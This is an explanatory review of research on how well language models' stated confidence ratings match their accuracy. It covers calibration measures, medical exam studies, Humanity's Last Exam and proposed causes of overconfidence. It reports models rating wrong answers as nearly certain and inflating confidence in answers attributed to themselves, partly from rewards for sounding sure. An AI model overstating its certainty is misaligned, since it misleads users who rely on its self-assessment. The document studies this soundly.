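A rating helps a reader only a little in judging a single answer. Without the rating, the best estimate is that a balneology answer has a 70% chance of being right. A rating of 5 raises that to 77%, and a rating of 4 lowers it to 57%, so even an answer rated 4 is more likely right than wrong.

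### Turning labels into probabilities

Measuring calibration on the five-point scale requires assigning a probability to each label. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives seven labels, from "very low" to "very high", the evenly spaced probabilities 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. The even spacing is a convention that the wording of the labels doesn't require.

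Once each rating has a probability, the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups (called bins) with similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all groups. Zero is the best score. If the five-point scale is evenly spaced, a 4 stands for 75% and a 5 for 100%. The gap in balneology is then 23.5 percentage points for the 5s and 18.2 for the 4s, and the weighted average is 0.22.

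Other ways of converting the ratings to percentages are just as defensible. For example, dividing the range from 0 to 100% into five equal bands and using the midpoint of each would make a 4 mean 70% and a 5 mean 90%.

| What 3, 4 and 5 stand for | ECE, balneology | ECE, endocrinology |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.03 | 0.04 |

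The last row is included to show how much the choice of conversion can change the result. GPT-5 looks badly overconfident in the first row and almost perfectly calibrated in the third, although its answers and ratings are the same. Any ECE for a five-point scale therefore depends partly on the conversion. The AUROC is the same in all three rows because the order of the ratings never changes. A 5 on such a short scale probably doesn't stand for exactly 100%.

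The Brier score avoids groups altogether. For each answer, it takes the stated probability p, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average over all answers:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)², with y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

A lower Brier score is better. An answer marked 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty. The Brier score also depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. A model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is still accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

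For GPT-5 in balneology, ignoring the ratings would give a Brier score of 0.209. Converting the ratings to 75% and 100% gives a worse score, 0.248. The best possible conversion, which requires knowing how accurate the answers at each rating turned out to be (57% and 77%), gives 0.200, only about 4% lower than ignoring the ratings.

### Larger studies with percentage scales

When models report their confidence as percentages, researchers don't have to convert the ratings. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, from the Charité hospital in Berlin, is the largest medical study of this kind with fairly recent models. The researchers asked six models the same 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a public collection of medical school questions.

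| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but noticeably more overconfident. The subject mattered more than the choice of model. Averaged over the six models, expected calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of the error in each subject is noise, because accuracy on 100 questions varies by chance. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% accurate would show an average gap of about 0.02 between confidence and accuracy even if all its answers fell in one confidence group, and more groups would increase the gap. That isn't enough to explain the threefold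 difference between the two subjects.

These results look much better than the ones from the Polish exams, but a low ECE doesn't show that the ratings are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The paper says that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions. That doesn't follow, because ECE also counts underconfidence. A model that rates every answer at 80% confidence and gets 90% right has an ECE of 0.10.

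In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) took 655 questions from medical licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965. Twelve models, all now old, chose an answer and divided 100% among the four options. The average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

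The gap between confidence in right and wrong answers was slightly wider in more accurate models. The six most accurate models had an average confidence of 72.5% when right and 69.4% when wrong, while the six least accurate averaged 79.6% and 79.5%. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, gave higher ratings when it was wrong. The paper reports the widest gap for GPT-4o, at 5.4 points, but its table shows 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B.

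A gap in averages is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, its AUROC would be about 0.60, and Llama-3-70B's would be about 0.57 because its scores varied more. These rough estimates are close to GPT-5's results on the Polish exams.

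Omar and colleagues also found that less accurate models tended to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.40. Qwen2-7B averaged 76% confidence and 46% accuracy, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence and 74% accuracy. This is a good reason not to choose a model by how sure it sounds, but it doesn't show which answers from a given model to trust.

### A low end that doesn't help

A study of psychiatry questions suggests that mistakes wouldn't necessarily become easier to find if models used low ratings more freely. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) gave 150 multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They showed each model the question and options and asked how likely it was, from 1 to 100, to produce an accurate and relevant response. Each model gave this rating before answering, so the rating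 described the question more than a particular choice.

Neither GPT-4's confidence scores nor GPT-4o's were related to correctness. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly but scored most of its answers below 20, including 82 of the 126 right ones (65%) and 15 of the 24 wrong ones (63%). Someone who checked all 97 answers with scores below 20 would have found 15 mistakes, about the same as in 97 answers picked at random (15 or 16 on average). GPT-4o scored every answer above 70, with averages of 82.0 when right and 81.8 when wrong.

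GPT-3.5 was the only model with a detectable link between confidence and correctness, and the link was weak. According to the abstract, the model's confidence was slightly lower when it was right, but the results table shows the opposite, with average confidence of 72.8 for right answers and 70.9 for wrong ones. The table is probably correct, because it also gives a positive correlation of 0.21, which is consistent with those averages.

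All three models are old, and asking for a rating before the answer is a harder test than the one in the Polish studies, because a model can't assess an answer it hasn't written yet. Even so, the GPT-4 result shows why counting low ratings isn't enough. The low ratings also have to fall on the questions the model gets wrong.

### Hard tests and easy tests

Whether models count as overconfident depends heavily on how hard the test is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan before collecting the results. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

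That average conceals two opposite errors. The hard set came from the analytical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which has five options per question like the Polish exams. The easy set came from the reading section of the SAT, a college admission test. Averaging the published figures over the 11 models gives:

| Question set | Questions | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
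|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 86 | 59% | 84% |
| SAT reading | 173 | 94% | 82% |

The models were 35 points more accurate on the SAT than on the LSAT, but their confidence was 2 points lower on the SAT. They were therefore overconfident on the LSAT and underconfident on the SAT.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. It doesn't require vanity or any other special bias. If confidence stays fairly level as questions get harder and accuracy falls, it will be too high on a hard test and too low on an easy one.

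How hard a question is depends on the model. Four of the 11 models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) got more than 95% of the LSAT questions right. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. GPT-4o, one of those seven, had 36% accuracy and an average confidence of 86%.

Michael and colleagues built the LifeEval test to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and gives the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables provide the actual chance. The models' confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the actual chance was 10%, and 81% for the twenty-year range, where it was 92%.

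Models give lower numbers when the question itself makes the difficulty obvious, but not low enough. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Memory may explain part of this difference, because an automated check found strong signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had used the actual life tables on 71% of the questions.

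A test with ready-made answers was harder for some models. Researchers showed each model an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked for the probability that it was correct. About 52% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence, while o3 averaged 54%.

Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. That is too few to change the averages much, but it means some of the clearest expressions of doubt are missing from the data. They also kept only questions that all 11 models had answered in a usable form, which cut the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86.

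*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar insensitivity on a graduate economics exam, though its models rated the difficulty of the problems, which is related to confidence but not the same. They rated the very hardest problems as hard, but their ratings of the other problems had little relation to how often they solved them.

The hard-easy effect also matters for the Polish results. Those exams were moderately difficult for GPT-5, and if it had given the same ratings on an easier exam, it could have looked underconfident.

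### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known hard test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced it, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because models were scoring above 90% on older tests. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

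Each model must also state its confidence. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports calibration error in percentage points. This measure is similar to ECE, but it takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. When the exam first came out, models typically got less than 10% of questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points.

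By autumn 2026 the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. For comparison, the table also gives the calibration error a model would have if it wrote 100% beside every answer, which equals its share of wrong answers.

| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second entry | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
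| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

(The model names come from two encyclopedia pages that reproduce Scale's results, *Humanity's Last Exam* with the figures for May 2026 and an earlier *Humanity's Last Exam* page with those for February.)

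Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more than half of the questions wrong, and its calibration was only slightly better than if it had rated every answer as certain. The second entry had almost the same accuracy, but its average confidence was at most about 67%, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. This shows that a model can be much better calibrated on questions this hard. But much of the fall in calibration errors since the exam's launch comes from higher accuracy. A model that rates every answer as nearly certain becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right.

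The exam's organisers accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models failed them, which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. The exam is therefore not a fair sample of hard questions, and the selection would make the models of the time look more overconfident than they would on equally obscure, unfiltered questions.

Errors in the answer key have the same effect. If the key is wrong, a correct answer given with high confidence counts as a confident mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty items and tested Gemini 3 Pro on both versions. On the full set, the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised items alone, the calibration error fell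 from 74 to 45.

So the published figures exaggerate the problem, but correcting the exam doesn't eliminate it. A model with 48% accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have an error of 52, and Gemini 3 Pro's error was still only three points lower.

### Trivia questions where the ratings work

The strongest evidence that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones comes from a small test of newer models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Each model gave a short answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. The AUROC was 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, far above anything in the medical studies.

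The other measures are consistent with this. ECE was 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.05 for Sonnet. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.042, about half the 0.083 it would have had by stating its overall accuracy every time. The equivalent improvement in balneology was 4%, even with the best possible conversion of the ratings.

These results are based on very few mistakes. After removing one disputed question, Meyer and colleagues had 99 answers from each model. DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet got eight wrong. If DeepSeek had made one more mistake, with the confidence of a typical right answer, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.96 to about 0.91. The researchers say that so few errors limit the study's statistical power.

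They also checked every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were actually right. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. The check was sensible, because an error in the key can easily make a confident right answer look like overconfidence. But they don't report checking the answers marked right, so any confident mistakes among those would have gone unnoticed.

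It isn't clear why the ratings worked so well here. The models are newer than the ones in the medical studies, and the scale is finer, which leaves fewer ties. Confidence may also be easier to rate on trivia, because a fact has often appeared in a model's training data either many times or hardly at all, whereas a specialist exam offers four plausible wrong options for each right one. Nobody has given these two models the Polish exams, so the evidence doesn't show which of these differences matter.

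Ratings could also separate true claims from false ones without going low. In a second part of the study, DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 short claims about the lives of 20 people and gave a confidence for each. Of these, 88 could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia, and the AUROC was 0.88. The five false claims still had an average confidence of 83%, compared with 92% for the true ones.

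## Why low ratings are rare

A model that never gives a 1 or a 2 may have no internal sign of doubt, or it may have one that doesn't affect the rating. In that case, the rating might express readiness to stand by an answer, or a preference for the model's own answers. The high ratings might also come from training that rewarded confident wording, or from copying the way people write ratings. Researchers have tested all of these ideas, mostly in 2026, but with different questions and scales from those in the Polish exam studies.

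### Whether models have a usable sign of doubt

If nothing inside a model varied with its chance of being right, the model could do no better than to give every answer the same rating. If it were allowed to skip questions, it would choose which to skip at random or by some surface feature of the question.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in four phases. In the first, GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the option it chose. These raw probabilities were far too extreme, so the researchers used a separate set of questions to make them less extreme. With only two options, this correction would turn a raw 98% into about 72%. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, and the corrected probability separated right answers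 from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

The second phase added a fifth option, abstention. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and did so more often where its probability in the first phase had been low. A drop of 10 percentage points in probability went with about 12 points more abstention. This effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how much related material a search found.

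So GPT-4o has a sign of doubt that is related to its behavior, yet it never gave a 1 or 2 when it rated 359 answers on three Polish exams.

In the third phase, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, because they needed to read and change its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average over 25 on which it was not. Then, while the model answered 500 other questions, they added this difference to its activations to push it towards high confidence, or added the reverse to push it towards low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, 28.2% with no push, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

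This is causal evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The pattern they added may therefore partly represent abstention itself, and we would expect adding it to change how often the model abstained. They also estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts also includes the probability of abstaining.

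The fourth phase told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but followed the rule loosely. When its corrected probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Whether a model's doubt affects its behaviour may depend on how the instruction is worded.

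Even an accurate report of this doubt would miss many mistakes. When GPT-4o could abstain, it got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, only about 5 points more than when it had to answer everything. Assuming it would have given its first-phase answers to the questions it skipped, about 60% of those answers would have been right. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. If a mistake looks the same as a correct answer inside the model, it can get a low rating only by luck.

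*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models' ratings fail to reflect their doubt. It compared stated confidence in five models with two other signals: how consistent a model's answers were when it answered repeatedly, and a measure based on its activations. These two signals agreed moderately with each other in most tests, but stated confidence had almost no correlation with either (0.086 overall, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

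### Ratings as a sign of commitment

A high rating might indicate that the model has chosen an answer, rather than that the answer is probably right. An exam requires an answer to every question, so under this explanation high ratings would be normal even for near-guesses. The ratings should also be better at predicting whether the model later stands by an answer than whether the answer is right.

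*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this prediction in two phases. In the first, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence with either one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. It was not told that it could later withdraw the answer. In the second, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

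Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence signal. One measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separates answers the model kept from answers it withdrew. The "decision–truth gap" is the second minus the first. If ratings have an AUROC of 0.60 for correctness and 0.75 for the later decision, for example, the gap is +0.15. These are the median gaps:

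| Confidence signal | Four ordinary chat models | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with ten labels | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | +0.20 | not tested |
| Token probability | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The ratings predicted the model's later decision better than they predicted the truth, while token probability predicted both about equally well. (The last figure comes from only two of the reasoning models. Token probability is also a poorer guide in such models, because the uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning and not just the final letter.)

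The gap alone doesn't show that the ratings measure commitment. If a model withdraws every answer it rates below 60, its ratings predict the withdrawals perfectly, no matter how well they predict correctness. So a gap would also appear if the ratings were honest but noisy estimates of correctness.

Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probability could account for. In the chat models, the remainder of the ten-label rating still predicted withdrawals (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). He concludes that the ratings partly reflect commitment, separate from any estimate of correctness.

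That conclusion is slightly too strong, because it assumes that random error in the ratings would predict neither outcome. If the model withdraws answers with low ratings, an error that lowers a rating also makes a withdrawal more likely, so the error would predict withdrawals. A model that consistently misjudges its chance of being right would produce the same results as one whose ratings reflect commitment. The experiment does show that the ratings and the later decisions share something that has little to do with being right.

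The activations of Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later withdraw an answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, using activations from right after the model had answered and before anyone had mentioned abstention. A similar classifier for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran also found the pattern of activity that distinguished high ratings from low ones, removed what it shared with token probability, and added the rest to the model's activations. Shifting the activations towards low confidence made the model withdraw more answers.

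This shows that an internal pattern connected with the ratings can change whether the model stands by an answer. Explaining the missing low ratings would require an experiment showing the reverse, that making the model more committed to an answer raises its ratings. Nobody has reported such an experiment for these models.

One result is also hard to explain by commitment. On a set of ten-option science questions, Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its answers 100, although none of the four chat models got even half of the questions right. Each of the four later withdrew at least 6% of its answers on this set. Most of the answers Gemma 4 withdrew must therefore have been rated 100, so the rating didn't reflect its readiness to stand by them either.

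### Whether models favour their own answers

In the Polish studies, the models always rated answers they had just given. If models rate an answer higher because it is their own, they should rate the same answer lower when it appears to come from someone else.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* made this comparison on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. Each message in a chat model's input is marked as coming from the user or from the model (the "assistant"). The researchers put an answer in the assistant's message in one version and in the user's message in the other, then asked the model in three ways how confident it was that the answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

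| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | +15.8 | +7.6 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +11.2 |
| Seven labels, "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +22.2 |

The effect varied a lot between models. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without options, with averages of 8 to 20 points for the six open models.

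Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which would raise their confidence in the user's answers. Their confidence in those answers was lower instead, so this tendency can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

However, the model did not choose the answers it rated. On the four-option questions, the researchers placed each option in the conversation in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. Both versions contain the same answers, which keeps the comparison fair. But on a real exam the model rates the option it preferred, which probably starts with a higher rating and has less room to rise. Part of the effect could also come from the extra turn in the conversation, or from the slight change in the question's wording from "your answer" to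 "the answer".

If the points on a five-point scale are evenly spaced from 0 to 100%, one step is 25 percentage points. An effect of 27 points would therefore raise a rating by about one step, such as from 2 to 3. That could eliminate many of the low ratings, but it couldn't turn a 2 into a 5.

Models were also too confident in answers that appeared to come from the user. Their confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared to come from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. Removing the ownership effect would therefore reduce the overconfidence but not eliminate it.

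### Training that rewards confident wording

Developers usually make a chatbot by training a base model to continue text, then training it on example conversations. Often they then add preference training, in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If reward models give higher scores to confident responses, this stage should push confidence ratings up whether or not the answers are right.

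Two studies from 2024 found such a preference. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of identical responses, adding a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The models consistently preferred the response with the higher score, even when people had rejected that response.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and statements expressing doubt −1.86. The human judgements showed a bias against doubt but no preference for certainty. Training on such scores would reward a model for leaving out doubt, but not necessarily for expressing certainty.

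Leng and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's preference changes what a chatbot learns. They trained two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One copy used the ordinary reward model. The other used a corrected one, which they had trained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The corrected version had a lower calibration error on all six test sets when the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning. These are the results on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions:

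| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41% | 0.46 | 87% |
| Ordinary preference training | 47% | 0.43 | 89% |
| Confidence prompts, ordinary reward model | 44% | 0.55 | 99% |
| Confidence prompts, corrected reward model | 47% | 0.40 | 87% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is an upper limit on average confidence. If the models were overconfident at every level, which is likely on questions this hard for them, their average confidence equals this limit.

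Only the reward model differs between the last two rows, so comparing them gives good causal evidence that a reward model can inflate stated confidence. But confidence was probably already far too high before preference training, and the corrected reward model seems only to have brought it back to that level. Comparing the first two rows gives even weaker evidence. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their table shows that for Llama 3 8B with direct answers, it lowered the calibration error on four of the six test sets.

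Newer models show a similar mixture. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models from 2024 and 2025. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.22 for the chat versions in normal use, while the average ECE of the stated percentages was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the chat versions. These figures cover all four options of each question, as in the ownership test. Training after the base stage made both measures worse, but the base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other training chat models receive.

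Some training rewards correct answers, for example in mathematics, rather than answers that people prefer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that such a reward favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because the stated confidence doesn't affect it. A wrong answer gets the same reward whether it is marked 1 or 5. So this kind of training gives models no direct incentive to raise their ratings, but it also doesn't lower ratings that are already too high.

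A reward can also favour high ratings when honesty earns the most. The same paper analyses a scheme in which the expected reward is proportional to

(pk + 1) × ln(ck + 1) − ck

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, c is the stated confidence, and k is a positive constant. The reward is highest when c equals p. But when p is 0.5 and k is 10, a model that states 0.8 loses only about half as much reward as one that states 0.2, although both are off by 0.3. Imperfect learning could therefore make stated confidence drift upwards. This is a mathematical result about one possible scheme, and the developers of the models in the exam studies may have used a quite different one.

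### Copying how people write ratings

People who rate their confidence in their own answers rarely write "1 out of 5". A model trained on such text might reproduce the usual ratings without using any estimate of its own. If so, its ratings should depend more on the surrounding text than on the question. Models tend to choose multiples of five on percentage scales, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

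In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the source of the ratings in the training data. They mainly used the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a rating and the rating given. They then estimated how strongly each text had influenced the rating by comparing how learning from the text and learning from the rating would each change the model.

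The main result is a ratio that is above 1 when texts about the subject win more of the comparisons than texts about confidence, and below 1 when they win fewer. The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B and 1.42 for the smaller OLMo2-7B, so the larger model seems to have drawn more on general talk about confidence, and the smaller one on material about the question.

These are estimates. The researchers didn't retrain a model without these texts, and they warn that such estimates sometimes predict the effect of retraining poorly. The ratios hardly changed when they left the rating out of the calculation (0.75 and 1.41). Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratios can't explain much about why a model wrote 0.9 and not 0.3.

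*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of copying from the prompt. It tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using ratings from 0 to 10. When the prompt included example answers with ratings, very high example ratings raised the models' own ratings, and identical example ratings made the models' ratings cluster together. Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text at the start of the prompt also raised the ratings and made them agree less with the token probabilities.

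This supports the idea that ratings in a single long chat influence each other, which could help explain the long runs of 5s on the Polish exams. But that influence can't explain why the first ratings were high.

Zhang and colleagues mainly set out to compare stated confidence with internal confidence. On eight classification tasks, they measured how closely each rating followed the token probability of the chosen answer. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, so token probability accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

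Ratings and internal confidence were more closely related when averaged over whole tasks and models, with a correlation of 0.48. But this was largely because chat models had higher values than base models on both measures. Within the chat models, the correlation between the averages was practically zero. The averages alone could therefore be misleading, because a rating is a poor guide to a model's internal confidence in a particular answer.

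In many of the chat models, the token probabilities were close to 100% on most questions, which left little variation for the ratings to match. A weak correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ratings fail to reflect an internal sign of doubt. The chat models' ratings also had a higher calibration error than the base models' ratings, 0.29 against 0.19. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as diagnostic, not causal. Unlike the Polish studies, they asked for the answer and the rating together.

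### Which causes could be at work on the exams

Most of these explanations can be true at the same time. A model could learn a habit of high ratings from ordinary text, preference training could strengthen it, and the model could then rate its own answers higher still. Commitment and ownership may be partly the same effect, if a model is more likely to stick with an answer that the conversation attributes to it. Only the idea that models have no usable sign of doubt conflicts with the evidence, at least for the models tested.

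Ownership has the strongest evidence of a causal effect on the ratings themselves, because the ratings changed when researchers changed who had given the answer. Changing the reward model or the example ratings also affected stated confidence, though the reward model test used small models from 2024. The experiments on activations show a causal effect on abstention, not on ratings. The only evidence so far for imitation of the training data comes from estimates of influence.

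No one has tested any of these explanations on the five-point exam studies. The exam researchers didn't record token probabilities or vary who had given the answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), but its questions are about short stories, only some of which contain enough evidence for a yes or no answer.

A direct test would be fairly easy with an open model. Researchers could give it one of the Polish exams, record the token probability of each answer, and ask for a rating on the five-point scale, once with the answer attributed to the model and once with it attributed to a user. In a separate run, they could let it abstain. They would also need to repeat the exam several times, because a good explanation has to cover why Gemini gave eight low ratings in paediatric surgery and at most one in diabetology.

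## Whether another scale, prompt or signal brings out doubt

Someone who wants a model to flag its doubtful answers can ask for the rating differently, measure something other than the rating, or change the reward for sounding sure. Most methods researchers have tried make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones, but few produce low ratings. The clearest case of low ratings comes from obscure factual questions that GPT-5 mini had already declined to answer. None of the tests below used the Polish exams, so how well the methods would work on them is partly guesswork.

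### Different numbers

The easiest change is to use different numbers for the scale in the prompt. Dai and Wang (2026) tried this in *Beyond 0–100* with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole-number rating, and explained that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest absolute certainty.

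On the usual 0 to 100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave a 95 on 42% of the questions, and Gemini gave a 100 on 68%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

Dai and Wang don't count the low ratings, but the spread they report limits how many there can be. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings span only about 12 points. That span has to include 95, its most common rating, so no more than about 5% of its ratings can be below 83. The same calculation puts the cutoff between 80 and 93 for the other five models, so all six rarely used the low end, even with a hundred extra points to choose from.

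To compare scales, Dai and Wang count a rating as "high" if it is above a cutoff near the top, and check how much more often right answers get a high rating than wrong ones do. Their measure, meta-d′, comes from psychology. In its simplest form it is

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers rated high) − z(share of wrong answers rated high)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If right and wrong answers get high ratings equally often, meta-d′ is zero. On the balneology exam, GPT-5 rated its confidence 5 on 75% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones, so the difference in z is 0.67 − 0.11, or 0.56.

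| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.68 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| 0–10 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| 0–20 | 1.92 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| 0–50 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| 0–100 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.51 |

The seventh model, Llama 3 8B, took part only in this comparison. The 0–5 scale had the lowest score for every model. It is the closest of the five to the scale in the Polish studies, which has one point fewer. The 0–20 scale did best, and Dai and Wang recommend it. It also spread the ratings out, though not necessarily into the low end. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ratings were about as varied as if it had used seven values equally often, compared with about three on the 0–100 scale.

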